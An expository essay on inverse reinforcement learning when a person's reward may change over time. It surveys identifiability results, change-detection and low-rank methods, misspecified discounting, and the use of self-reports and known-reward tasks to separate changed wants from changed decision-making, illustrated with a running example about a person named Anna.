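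But Anna's behaviour cannot show that she is competent, because the mirror-image explanation fits everything she does. Competence is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so the score does not refute their theorem. Kosoy's defence is that people recognise their irrational behaviour as irrational and act differently once they learn about it. That gives us a reason to separate their mistakes from their wants only if we already trust their judgement about which is which.

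A reader of Kosoy's post raised a different objection, which is that powerful planners can have short programs. If a planner p turns the reward R into Anna's policy, the policy's description is at most K(p) + K(R) bits long, plus a constant. Her own policy is one of those that do as well as hers, so log₂(1/q) can't exceed that length by more than a constant either. Subtracting K(R) leaves

score(R) ≤ K(p) + constant

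With a perfect planner whose program is 200 bits long, Anna's real reward could therefore score only about 200, however well she did. Kosoy agreed that this is a problem and called the current version a toy model. A realistic version would include computing time in its measure of complexity, so a policy could count as complex because it takes a lot of computation to work out.

Even for an ideal agent, the score doesn't identify a unique reward. Kosoy had conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two utility functions, they must agree up to a constant and a positive factor around each possible history. After another reader's question, Kosoy marked the conjecture as false. One utility function can equal the other everywhere except after an action the agent never takes, where it is zero. For example, if Anna never hires a driver, her behaviour may not show how she would feel about being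 driven, which an assistant would need to know before hiring a driver for her.

Kosoy also points out that an observer can presumably infer the utility function more or less perfectly only when the agent's score is extremely high. Such an agent is already optimal, so an assistant that learned the agent's utility function could not improve on the agent's behavior.

The utility functions in this proposal apply to whole histories, so a reward that changes with the date is a single function with a longer description. The observer should accept a change of reward if it raises log₂(1/q) by more than it raises K(U). Unlike the penalties for changes, this rule depends on the data, because a change has to make Anna look more competent by enough to outweigh the added description length.

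However, the score can't represent a change of planner. Suppose Anna's past behavior shows that she wants to be on time, but then she starts oversleeping. Suppose also that each late morning lowers log₂(1/q) by 3 bits if her wants stayed the same, and that describing a change of reward and a change back takes 20 bits. After six late mornings, the loss is 18 bits, and the observer still concludes that she is failing to do what she wants. After seven, the loss is 21 bits, and the observer concludes that she wanted to be late. The observer would therefore mistake a two-week illness for a change of wants.

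Hidden sign reversals score badly because Anna does poorly at getting what she supposedly wants on each morning when her reward is reversed, and because listing the dates of the reversals makes the utility function longer. The observer will therefore prefer the history in which she consistently does well, and will be wrong if the reversals really happened.

### Regularisation in machine learning

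Engineers who fit models to data usually favour simplicity through *regularisation* rather than by comparing description lengths. Regularisation adds a penalty to the model's prediction error, often the sum of the squares of its parameters, so that fitting favours small parameter values. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's post when it was republished in a series on value learning, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to arbitrary regularisation techniques, though he took it as a sign that they would fail too. No published proof appears to settle the question.

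In a review that NeurIPS published with the paper, one reviewer agreed that regularisation does not guarantee finding the true reward but wrote that it still gives close enough performance, with some guarantees.

In typical methods, these guarantees depend on a fixed planner. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a method that treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features and the person as roughly optimal. Its penalty then selects one reward from those that differ only in scale. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) assumes noisy rationality and uses a normalisation rule to select one of the rewards that fit. If the person is not noisily rational, the rule still selects a single reward, but it may not be the person's own.

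When the observer also has to fit the planner, a reward and its negative can still be equally simple. Suppose the planner is a neural network that multiplies a reward R by a weight W and adds a constant b. Everything it does afterwards depends only on the result, x = WR + b. Reversing the signs of W and R changes neither x nor the sum of squares, so the original and reversed explanations have exactly the same penalty, whereas Proposition 8 only guarantees that their description lengths are within c bits of each other.

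The zero reward does not always have the lowest penalty. Suppose Anna's behaviour requires x = 2. With the zero reward, b has to be 2, which gives a penalty of 4. Setting W, R and b all to 1 gives a penalty of 3, so fitting would produce a non-zero reward. The zero reward does have the lowest penalty if x is between 0 and 1, or for any x if the engineers leave constants like b out of the penalty, as they often do. Shah was therefore right to be cautious, because whether fitting leads to this degenerate explanation depends on details of the penalty.

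For a person who changes, engineers could penalise the square of each change from one morning to the next. Let W stay at 1, and suppose Anna's new habit requires x to rise by 3. If the penalty is 1 times the square of the change in R plus 2 times the square of the change in b, the solution with the smallest penalty raises R by 2 and b by 1, for a total of 6. The weights 1 and 2 determine how the change is split between the reward and the planner. Swapping them gives the same total penalty and the same behaviour, but R rises by 1 and b by 2.

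Engineers often choose the strength of a penalty by testing which setting best predicts data held back from fitting. That test can't distinguish between these two measures of simplicity, because they predict the same behaviour. Penalising changes in reward does discourage hidden sign reversals, since moving a reward from 1 to −1 overnight is a large change. But a reward history with every sign reversed from the start has the same penalty as the original.

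A penalty on the distance from a particular planner could break this tie. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in an attempt that starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. If that planner were the reference point, the reversed planner would receive a larger penalty than one close to noisy rationality, so the observer could reject the mirror image. But the penalty would depend on a claim about how people act on their wants, and would no longer measure simplicity alone.

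## Which assumptions make a changing reward recoverable from behaviour?

Fixing the planner rules out the degenerate explanations, but if the person is noisily rational and looks ahead, their behaviour still leaves one number in the reward undetermined for each state and time step. Restricting how the reward may change doesn't help on its own, because an unrestricted planner can then account for everything the person did. Researchers who recover changing rewards from behaviour therefore choose a planner before looking at the data, and then limit how the reward may change.

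### The fewest changes of reward

Shehab and colleagues choose the noisily rational planner that looks ahead. They then pick the reward sequence with the fewest switches among those that produce the observed policy, citing Occam's razor. A switch is any step at which the reward function differs from the previous step's.

The switch dates can be found quickly and exactly, although problems of this kind are usually hard because the number of possible sets of dates grows exponentially with time. The algorithm starts at the last step and uses binary search to find the longest final stretch that a single reward function can explain. It places a switch at the start of that stretch and repeats the search on the remaining steps. Checking whether one reward function explains a stretch only requires solving a system of linear equations.

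Suppose Anna snoozes with probability 0.8 on the first six of ten workdays and 0.3 on the last four, and the calendar determines her next state whatever she does. A single reward function can explain the tenth morning alone. The algorithm first finds that no single reward function explains mornings 5 to 10, then that one explains 7 to 10, and then that none explains 6 to 10. So there is a switch between the sixth and seventh mornings. A second reward function explains the first six, so one switch is enough to explain all ten.

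It is not obvious that this greedy method is exact. Anna looks ahead, so the values that the algorithm assigns to states at the start of a late stretch affect what she does in the stretch before it. A bad choice for the late stretch might seem to force an extra switch earlier on. It never does. Suppose a constant reward r explains the earlier stretch if the states that follow have values ν(s), but the algorithm has given them values V(s). Let d(s) = V(s) − ν(s), and add d to the value of each state at every step of the earlier stretch. The reward that produces the same policy is then

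r(s, a) + d(s) − γ E[d(s′)]

This is still the same at every step, because d doesn't depend on time. (The published proof adjusts the reward at the last step of the stretch only, which would itself introduce a switch, but the result holds with the adjustment above.)

The rest of the argument works backwards from the final step. The algorithm extends the last reward function as far back as a single reward function can fit the behaviour, so no other solution can have an earlier last switch. The same then holds for each earlier switch, so no other solution can cover every step with fewer switches. If several sets of switch dates tie for the fewest, the algorithm returns the earliest.

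Shehab and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent in a 5 × 5 grid over 50 steps. They drew ten random reward functions and changed each at five random times, by up to 0.1 at the smallest change and up to 0.4 at the largest. They compared the stretches the algorithm found with the true ones, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random guesses.

| Data given to the algorithm | Average switches found (true number 5) | Agreement with the true stretches |
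|---|---|---|
| The exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 runs | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000,000 runs | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 2,000,000 runs | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 400,000 runs | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 200,000 runs | 1.1 | 0.39 |

The score covers only the dates of the switches, not the rewards. The algorithm never found too many switches, and with less data it found fewer, so someone with 200,000 runs would conclude that the agent's reward had changed about once. This is because the algorithm puts a margin of error around each estimated probability and accepts any reward function that fits within the margins. If the 200,000 runs visited all 25 squares equally often, each square would have about 8,000 visits at each step. For an action with probability 0.2, the margin on the logarithm of the probability would then be about 0.14, which is larger than the smallest reward changes. With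 eight million runs, it would be 0.02.

For a real person the margin is much wider. Shehab and colleagues set the margin on a probability at

ε = √( log(2 / (1 − δ)) / 2n )

where n is the number of times the observer has seen the person in that state at that step, and δ is the level of confidence, 0.9999 in their experiments. Anna lives through each morning once, so n is 1 and ε is 2.2. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 2.2 excludes nothing, and the observer will find no switches whatever Anna does. At 95% confidence the margin is still 1.4. To bring it down to 0.1 at the original confidence, she would have to live through the same morning about 500 times. The observer could pool neighbouring mornings instead, but only by assuming that her policy hardly changed between them, which settles part of the question in advance.

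Simplicity works in these experiments because the simulated agent has the planner that the algorithm assumes. If an analyst assumed the reversed planner instead and ran the same algorithm on the same policy, it would return the same switch dates with the sign of every reward reversed.

### A few wants with changing weights

If a person's wants drift a little every day, counting switches doesn't help. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) proposes a model for this case. In the model, an animal has a few *goal maps*, each of which assigns a reward to every place. One map might assign a high reward to the water and none elsewhere. The animal's reward at any moment is a weighted sum of the maps. The maps stay fixed while the weights follow a Gaussian random walk, so each weight equals its previous value plus a small random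 step.

This greatly reduces the number of values the observer has to estimate. On a grid with 25 squares and 50 steps, a separate reward for each square at each step would take 1,250 numbers, while two maps and their weights take 150. Ashwood and colleagues recovered the maps and weights accurately from 200 simulated runs, using 160 of them for fitting. They then applied the model to two groups of ten mice that had spent seven hours in the dark exploring a labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. For the mice kept short of water, they found a "water" map and a "home" map.

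The model compensates for the lack of repetition by using the same sequence of weights in every run. For Anna, this would mean finding a few hundred people whose wants change in the same way and at the same times as hers.

The model also can't fully separate the animal's wants from its planner, because the size of the weights determines how random the animal's choices are. If all of a mouse's weights halve from one hour to the next, the mouse may care half as much about everything, or it may care as much as before and choose more randomly. Ashwood and colleagues leave out a separate noise setting because the weights already cover it, so the results show every change in the mouse's consistency as a change in its wants.

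Shehab and colleagues drop the random walk but still assume that rewards are built from a few underlying features, which the observer need not know. The rewards can be written as a table with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each time step. If every column is a weighted sum of the same two features, the table has rank at most 2. The observer can therefore look for the lowest-rank table that produces the policy. Finding it exactly is hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, as the usual substitute for rank.

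Shehab and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent that cared about a home square and a water square, with weights that followed a random walk. The method recovered both features more cleanly than their implementation of Ashwood and colleagues' method, although it had many more demonstrations to work from. Rank alone cannot identify the true features, because "home plus water" and "home minus water" span the same tables as "home" and "water". Shehab and colleagues aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, which nobody could do for a real person.

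They also checked whether the recovered rewards still work when the environment changes. They gave each method the agent's exact policy in an open grid, then computed the best policy for its recovered rewards in two new grids. One had walls, and the other had "sticky" squares, where the agent stays put with probability 0.8 whatever action it takes. The scores measure how well each policy predicts the behaviour of an agent with the true rewards, and values nearer zero are better.

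| Policy used in the new grid | Walls | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the true rewards | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Best for the low-rank rewards | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Best for the rewards from the method of Ashwood and colleagues | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Best for a single reward that never changes | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| The old policy, reused as it was | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank rewards come close to the true ones in both grids. The two baselines do worse, even though one assumed the random walk that generated the weights and the other was given the true features. In the grid with walls, both do worse than reusing the old policy, so recovering a reward under the wrong restriction can be less useful than recovering none. Shehab and colleagues report no such test for the fewest-switches method.

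### Sudden switches between a few goals

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) replaces gradual drift with jumps between a few fixed reward functions. The jumps follow a Markov chain, so the chance of moving to another goal depends only on the current one. This does not fit an animal that gives up after repeated failure, because the chance of switching does not depend on how many times it has failed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) includes recent history in the state. The computation required grows quickly, since tracking two positions in the labyrinth turns 127 states into 16,129.

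Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network to summarise the history instead. At each step the network gives each goal a probability, and the observed action then updates these probabilities. Suppose Anna snoozes with probability 0.9 when she wants to be late and 0.2 when she wants to be on time, and the network gives the two goals equal probability. If she snoozes, the probability that she wants to be late rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. The method re-estimates each reward function from all the steps, weighted by these probabilities, updates the network, and repeats.

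Sheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent whose frustration grew each time it hit a barrier. After c collisions, it switched between pursuing its goal and giving up with probability 0.15c, capped at 0.9. From 1,024 runs, their method recovered the agent's values under both goals better than the Markov-chain model. On the mouse data, it also predicted held-out behaviour better than the model that adds history to the state, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73. It found three goals, which Sheng and colleagues call water, home and explore.

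The simulated test is stronger evidence because its true goals are known. For the mice, better prediction shows only that the model describes their behaviour well. Sheng and colleagues chose three goals partly because the task has two obvious ones, and predictions kept improving slightly as they allowed more goals. The "explore" goal has no clear target, and the mouse's choices under it are less decisive, so a mouse that still wanted water but had begun to choose more randomly might look much the same.

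Even the switches between water and home may not be changes in what the mouse wants. The port gives water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse with a fixed reward for drinking and a sense of how long ago it last drank would also leave and come back later. The model finds switches because its reward functions do not include the time since the last drink.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that the observed agents perform gradient ascent on their reward. It updates its reward estimate in steps of constant size so that it can track a reward that jumps at unknown times. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) breaks behaviour into recurring patterns and converts their changing weights into reward weights. The conversion uses the noisily rational formula for the value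 of future states, so this method also requires the planner to be specified before the reward can be inferred.

These models also differ in the foresight they assume. Shehab and colleagues assume that the person knows how her wants will change and plans for it, while Ashwood and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues assume that she plans as if her present wants will last. Suppose Anna sets an alarm on Sunday night. Without foresight, she must already care about being on time, but with foresight she may not start caring until Monday morning. The inferred date of the change therefore depends on which kind of planner the researcher assumes.

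### The smallest change of taste

Economists can study purchases without assuming a formula for noise or a rule for how tastes evolve. Adams and colleagues assume a rational consumer whose taste for one good changes, and compute the smallest change that makes her purchases consistent.

Suppose Anna buys 4 packets of cigarettes and 2 lunches when a packet costs 2 and a lunch costs 1. She spends 10, and could have bought 2 packets and 5 lunches for 9. Later a packet costs 1 and a lunch costs 2. Now she buys 2 packets and 5 lunches for 12, although her old bundle would have cost only 8. If her tastes were stable, she would have to prefer each bundle to the other, which is impossible. Her purchases make sense if, at the new prices, she acts as though a packet cost more than 3, because the old bundle would then have cost more than the one she bought. So her willingness to pay for a packet must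 have fallen by more than 2.

For longer records, Adams and colleagues minimise the sum of the squared changes in taste, measured from the first period, subject to inequalities of this kind. This gives a lower bound, because the consumer's tastes may have moved further, or back and forth, in ways that can't be detected from her purchases. In data on British households since 1980, they found that tastes had shifted away from tobacco more among better-educated groups. A shift can be so large that the consumer would now have to be paid to smoke as much as she used to.

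The bound holds only if the consumer is rational, which matters in the case of tobacco. Adams and colleagues expect tastes for tobacco to have changed because people became more aware that it harms their health. But a person who always wanted to be healthy and used to underestimate the danger has corrected a mistake. In the terms of the no-free-lunch theorem, her planner changed, but her reward function didn't. Both accounts fit the same purchases and the same fall in willingness to pay. An adviser would need to know which was true to decide whether her earlier smoking served her interests.

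### Watching the same person in two environments

Seeing a person act under different conditions removes some ambiguity about a fixed reward. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in two environments, or under two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant if the two differ enough. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed that a computer can check whether they differ enough by testing whether a matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states.

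The proof compares the two policies. With the noise level set to 1, subtracting one from the other gives

log π₁(a | s) − log π₂(a | s) = [r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a)] + γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₁(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] + v₂(s)

where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two environments and v is the value of a state. If the reward is the same in both, the bracket is zero. On the grid with 25 squares and five actions, that leaves 125 equations for 50 unknown values. If the reward may have changed between the two observations, the bracket adds 125 unknowns, and any values at all will fit.

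Suppose Anna buys a better mattress, which leaves her rested whether or not she snoozes, and her probability of snoozing then falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If her wants stayed the same, she had been snoozing to be rested the next day. But she may have snoozed because she enjoyed it, and stopped enjoying it around the time the mattress arrived.

With more data, the observer can at least detect that the assumption of one planner and one reward function is false, but cannot tell whether the planner or the reward changed. On the grid, the 125 equations determine only 49 numbers, which leaves 76 equations to test that assumption. Most changes of reward will violate some of them.

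The more similar the environments are, the more a small change in reward distorts the estimate. Suppose tomorrow is Anna's last day, and the new mattress only raises her chance of being rested after getting up from 0 to 5%. The observer then has to multiply the mattress's apparent effect by 20 to estimate the full value of being rested. If her liking for snoozing changes by just 0.1 in the meantime, the estimate is off by 2.

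Observing two people at the same time could replace observing one person twice, if both wanted the same things on the same dates. But Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of people is enough to remove all ambiguity when the state includes an *exogenous* variable, such as the weather, whose next value depends only on its own previous value. The date is also such a variable, so their result covers any changing reward that the observer writes as a fixed reward over states and dates. Adding the same bonus to every action on a given date wouldn't change anyone's choices, so the observer can never learn whether Anna enjoys Mondays more than Tuesdays. This ambiguity matters little to an assistant that can't change the date either.

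Observing behaviour under a second discount factor often adds no information about the reward. According to Rolland and colleagues, it makes the reward fully recoverable only if the person's actions have sufficiently varied effects on the next state. On Anna's original mornings, the calendar determines the next state, so she behaves the same whether she is patient or impatient.

### What a wrong planner does to the answer

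Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of how people act on their wants will be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow settings. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models led to smaller ones. When the reward may change over time, a wrong model can also lead to inferring changes that never happened.

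In Anna's ten-day job, getting up earns her 0.05 on every later day and snoozing earns her 0.18 at once. Suppose she is noisily rational, looks ahead without discounting, and wants the same things throughout. Her log-odds of getting up then start at 0.27 and fall by 0.05 a day. An observer with the right planner finds no reward switches, but one who assumes that she ignores the future finds nine, one every night. If Anna instead ignored the future and her liking for snoozing grew by 0.05 every day, she would behave in exactly the same way. The fewest-switches algorithm with the forward-looking planner would then find no switches, even though her wants had changed nine times.

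Discounting is a likely source of such errors. Most methods assume *exponential* discounting, which reduces the weight of a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay. Experiments suggest that people are closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), with k > 0. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later benefit 30. With k = 1, the plan looks worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising looks worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she doesn't exercise.

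Her reward function is the same at both moments, but an exponential discounter with these rewards would not pay for a membership and then go home. An observer who assumes exponential discounting therefore has to infer different rewards. The explanation with the fewest reward switches is that she likes buying gym memberships and dislikes exercise, which requires no switches. An assistant that acted on this explanation would buy her more memberships.

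Knowing how the person discounts does not fully solve the problem. Two theorems in the 2025 paper apply to an observer who knows exactly how she plans but wants to use the inferred reward with a different discount function, as an assistant might when planning on her behalf. Both assume noisy rationality and an environment that always ends within a fixed number of steps. Theorem 8 requires only that the two discount functions differ at some delay of up to n − 1 steps, where n is the number of states. Then, in at least one environment, every reward function has a counterpart that leads to the same behaviour under the person's discounting but different behaviour under the other discount function. Theorem 9 covers almost every environment, as long as the person's actions affect her chance of reaching at least one state before the end, but it requires the two functions to discount the next step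 differently. The theorems prove that such counterparts exist, but they do not establish whether a given algorithm will choose the wrong one or how serious the error would be.

A twin for Anna's reward function is easy to construct. Suppose she gives tomorrow half the weight of today, tomorrow is the last day, and snoozing leaves her rested. Under the original reward function, getting up is worth 1 more than snoozing, and being rested is worth nothing. The twin reduces the reward for snoozing by 5 and adds 10 for being rested tomorrow. At half weight these changes cancel, so she behaves the same under both functions. An assistant that gives tomorrow a weight of 0.9 values the added 10 at 9, which makes snoozing better than getting up by 3 under the twin. It would therefore let her sleep under the twin but wake her under the original.

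## Can evidence beyond observed choices separate a changed reward from a changed planner?

Anna snoozed on workdays in March but got up in October. She may have come to like her job, which is a change of reward. Or she may still want to sleep late but fear her new manager, which we can count as a change of planner. Her mornings fit both explanations. An observer could also ask her, study how she makes decisions, or watch her on tasks where the observer already knows what she wants, but none of this evidence reveals her reward without a further assumption.

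### What people say about themselves

An answer to a question is an action, so Anna's full policy already includes it. Suppose someone asks why she now gets up, and she can reply "my tastes changed" or "I was pressured". By Theorem 1, whichever reply she gives, every reward function still has a planner that produces both that reply and her morning behavior.

Her reply is informative only if the observer assumes something about when people give it. Suppose the observer considers the two accounts equally likely. Suppose also that people whose tastes changed say so 90% of the time, while people under pressure are often afraid to admit it and do so only 40% of the time. If Anna says she was pressured, the probability that she was is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. If she says her tastes changed, the probability that they did is only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If pressured people admitted it just 5% of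 the time, a reply of "I was pressured" would lower the probability of pressure from 50% to 33%. The observer can't learn which of these rates is right by collecting more replies, because that would require knowing independently who had been pressured.

Trusting only some kinds of statement is also an assumption. *What is ambitious value learning?* is an essay about inferring everything a person cares about from their behaviour. In the comments, a reader suggested starting with what people say about how they want their lives to go. The author replied that this treats people as possibly mistaken in everything except those statements, and thought this assumption was better than most models of human error but could still be wrong. The reader admitted to being "almost certainly" mistaken about how they want their own life to go.

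When a person's wants can change, the observer also has to assume that their way of reporting those wants stays the same. If Anna answers the same question differently in March and October, either her wants or her way of reporting them may have changed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

Some methods ask for comparisons instead of explanations. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), people choose between short stretches of a robot's behaviour. In one example, two people want the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but only one believes it can move through walls, so they may disagree about which stretch is more promising. The method models each choice as depending on the reward within the stretch and on how well the person expects things to go afterwards. It can recover the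 reward even if those expectations are wrong.

False beliefs belong to the planner, so such a method could in principle show that Anna's answers changed because she learned something, not because her wants changed. But it relies on an assumed formula for how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can be influenced to express their preferences in closer agreement with an assumed model. If someone influenced Anna this way between March and October, her answers could change while her reward stayed the same.

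### How many true answers an observer needs

Suppose Anna always answers truthfully and knows exactly what she wants. If her reward function is fixed, her bedside assistant needs to ask about it only once. If it can change, each answer is accurate only until the next change, and if that change is hidden, the assistant can't tell that the answer is out of date.

We can work out how many questions it takes to reconstruct her past. Suppose her reward function changed exactly c times over T mornings, and there are r possible reward functions. Counting histories in the same way as compatible sequences, the observer needs at least

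log₂ [C(T − 1, c) · r · (r − 1)^c]

yes-or-no questions in the worst case, rounded up. With three reward functions and 100 mornings, that is 2 questions if nothing changed and 33 if there were five changes.

A simple strategy comes close to this minimum. The observer asks whether Anna's wants changed in the first 50 mornings, and keeps halving the range until they find the first change. The same search finds each later change. Each search takes at most seven questions, or 35 for all five changes. Two more questions identify her original reward function, and each later reward function takes one question because only two alternatives remain. The total is at most 42 questions.

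The observer must ask about periods, though, not just single mornings. If Anna may have changed twice, she might have wanted something different on only one morning, and an observer who asks only what she wanted on particular mornings may have to ask about all 100 to rule that out.

An assistant that acts for her as she goes along can't ask about changes that haven't happened yet. Suppose it asks every k mornings, each question costs her q in annoyance, and each change reverses whether she wants to be woken. If a change is equally likely to fall on any night between two questions, the assistant acts on an outdated answer for (k − 1)/2 mornings on average. With rewards of 1 and −1, each mistake costs 2, so the expected total cost is at most

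qT/k + c(k − 1)

This is lowest when k = √(qT/c). Over 250 workdays with five changes and q = 0.5, the assistant should ask every five workdays. It then asks 50 questions, and the total is at most 45. If her wants were fixed, it would need only one question, for a total of 0.5. The best number of questions grows with the square root of the number of changes, so with four times as many changes, the assistant should ask twice as many questions. To guarantee no mistakes, it would have to ask every morning.

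If every change in what Anna wants also changed her habits, the assistant could ask her once at the start and again after each change of habit. Five changes would then require only six answers. The assistant has to ask regularly because some changes in what she wants don't show in her habits.

Unreliable answers are a bigger problem when the reward changes, because the observer has fewer chances to repeat a question. If each answer is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the majority of five answers is right 94% of the time. An observer who asks once a day can collect five answers about a fixed reward in a week, but if the reward changes daily, they get only one answer about each day's reward.

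### How the person decides

Two people can make the same choice for opposite reasons, and how they reached it may show which reason each had. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, a post that credits its example to Xavier O'Rourke, describes the last round of a poker game between Alice and Bob. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, Alice has a full house, kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want to win the money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by losing.

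| | Alice judges by the cards | Alice judges by Bob's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | calls | folds |
| Wants Bob to win | folds | calls |

Alice calls, so either she wants the money and has judged by the cards, or she wants to lose and has judged by Bob's confidence.

Alice's other poker hands may not show whether she wants Bob or money. If she wants Bob, she may have played hard earlier so that he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. If she wants money, she may still accept him as a consolation prize. She also has obvious reasons to lie about both romance and poker. A reader of the post suggested that people who are unsure what they want may decide afterwards, so if Alice ends up with Bob, she will conclude that she wanted him. Similarly, after months of getting up out of fear, Anna might sincerely say that she likes her job.

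Armstrong and Mindermann give two short programs Alice might be following. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Anyone who could read Alice's program would seem to know whether she wanted to win or lose. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which concerns only what an observer can infer from the policy.

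But the reader has to know what the numbers in the program mean. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* combines the two programs by setting

P = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂

where h₁ depends on the cards, h₂ depends on Bob's behaviour, and a is the weight on the cards. The number h₁ rises as Alice's hand gets better, so it clearly measures the strength of her hand. The meaning of h₂ is less clear. Alice may take Bob's confidence as a sign of strong cards, or she may think he is bluffing. If she folds because of h₂, she may be trying to save her money or trying to lose.

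The post describes evidence that would support reading h₂ as Alice's estimate of the chance of winning. For example, h₂ might move in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, or it might also rise when Alice's cards are better. For people, brain scans could provide some evidence by showing how the brain handles particular concepts.

To detect a change, an observer would have to repeat these checks. Suppose Alice calls one Friday and folds the next, with the same cards and the same behaviour from Bob. Reading her program on both dates shows which part changed. If it used to call when P was above 0.5 and now calls when P is below 0.5, she seems to have started wanting to lose, which is a change of reward. If instead a has dropped from 1 to 0, she wants the same thing but has stopped judging by the cards, which is a change of planner.

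That comparison works only if P means the same thing on both Fridays. If P represented her chance of winning on the first Friday and her chance of losing on the second, reversing the rule would leave her wants and choices unchanged. The observer therefore has to check what P means on each date, for instance by seeing how it changes when Bob reveals his cards. Doing this for Anna would require repeated measurements of her brain and a way to identify the parts that represent her wants, if there are any.

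### Tasks where the reward is already known

An observer who knows what someone wants in one task can learn from their behaviour how they plan. The observer can then assume that they plan the same way in other tasks and infer what they want there. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on twelve kinds of simulated person moving around 14 × 14 grids. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave too much weight to the near future or misjudged probabilities. Half of the twelve kinds also chose with some randomness.

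Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to model the planner, using 7,000 policies with known rewards, and then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. They also tried learning the planner and all the rewards together from 8,000 policies with no known rewards, starting from a network trained to plan optimally. Each score below is the true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

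| Method | Average over all twelve | Optimal person | Noisily rational person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, from an optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| The same, without the optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
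| Exact planning instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. Without known rewards or a planner initialized to be optimal, the method recovered almost nothing useful, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem. Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because for an optimal person the exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned one only 86.9%. They concluded that the loss from using a network outweighed the benefit of learning the person's biases.

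Later work has reduced that loss. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025, *Supervised Reward Inference*) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner, and report near-ceiling performance on the same benchmark. They prove that with enough data the method becomes as accurate as the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that the relation between behaviour and rewards is the same in training and in use.

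The earlier method also needs this condition. Suppose an observer knows Anna's planner perfectly up to a certain day. If the planner can change in any way after that day, every later sequence of rewards fits her behaviour, just as if the observer had never studied her.

Even if the planner rarely changes, earlier tests gradually become useless. Suppose tests in March show that Anna snoozes if she wants to be late and gets up if she wants to be on time. Each day there is a 1% chance that a new planner replaces hers, and a coin toss decides how the new planner responds to each want. Later, an observer who considers the two wants equally likely sees her snooze. On the day of the tests, the observer could have been certain from this that she wanted to be late. After 100 days, the tested planner is still in place with probability 0.99^100, about 37%, so the probability that she wants to be late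 is 68%. After a year it is 51%, so her snoozing is almost no evidence of what she wants.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) cites a finding that the same person looks further ahead at some moments of a task than at others. Its model lets foresight depend on the current state, but assumes that the reward is the same at every depth of planning. A planner that varies by a fixed rule is still a single planner, so an observer could learn that rule from known tasks. It becomes difficult to tell a changed planner from a changed reward when the rule itself changes.

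Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, use known rewards to estimate what simulated drivers tend to ignore, such as ice or traffic cones. In their model, a driver decides what to attend to at the start of each trip and doesn't reconsider along the way. They found that a bias to ignore cones was easier to detect than a bias to ignore parked cars, because hitting a parked car is penalised so heavily that drivers usually attend to parked cars despite the bias. An observer could therefore miss a change in a bias that would matter a great deal if it affected behaviour.

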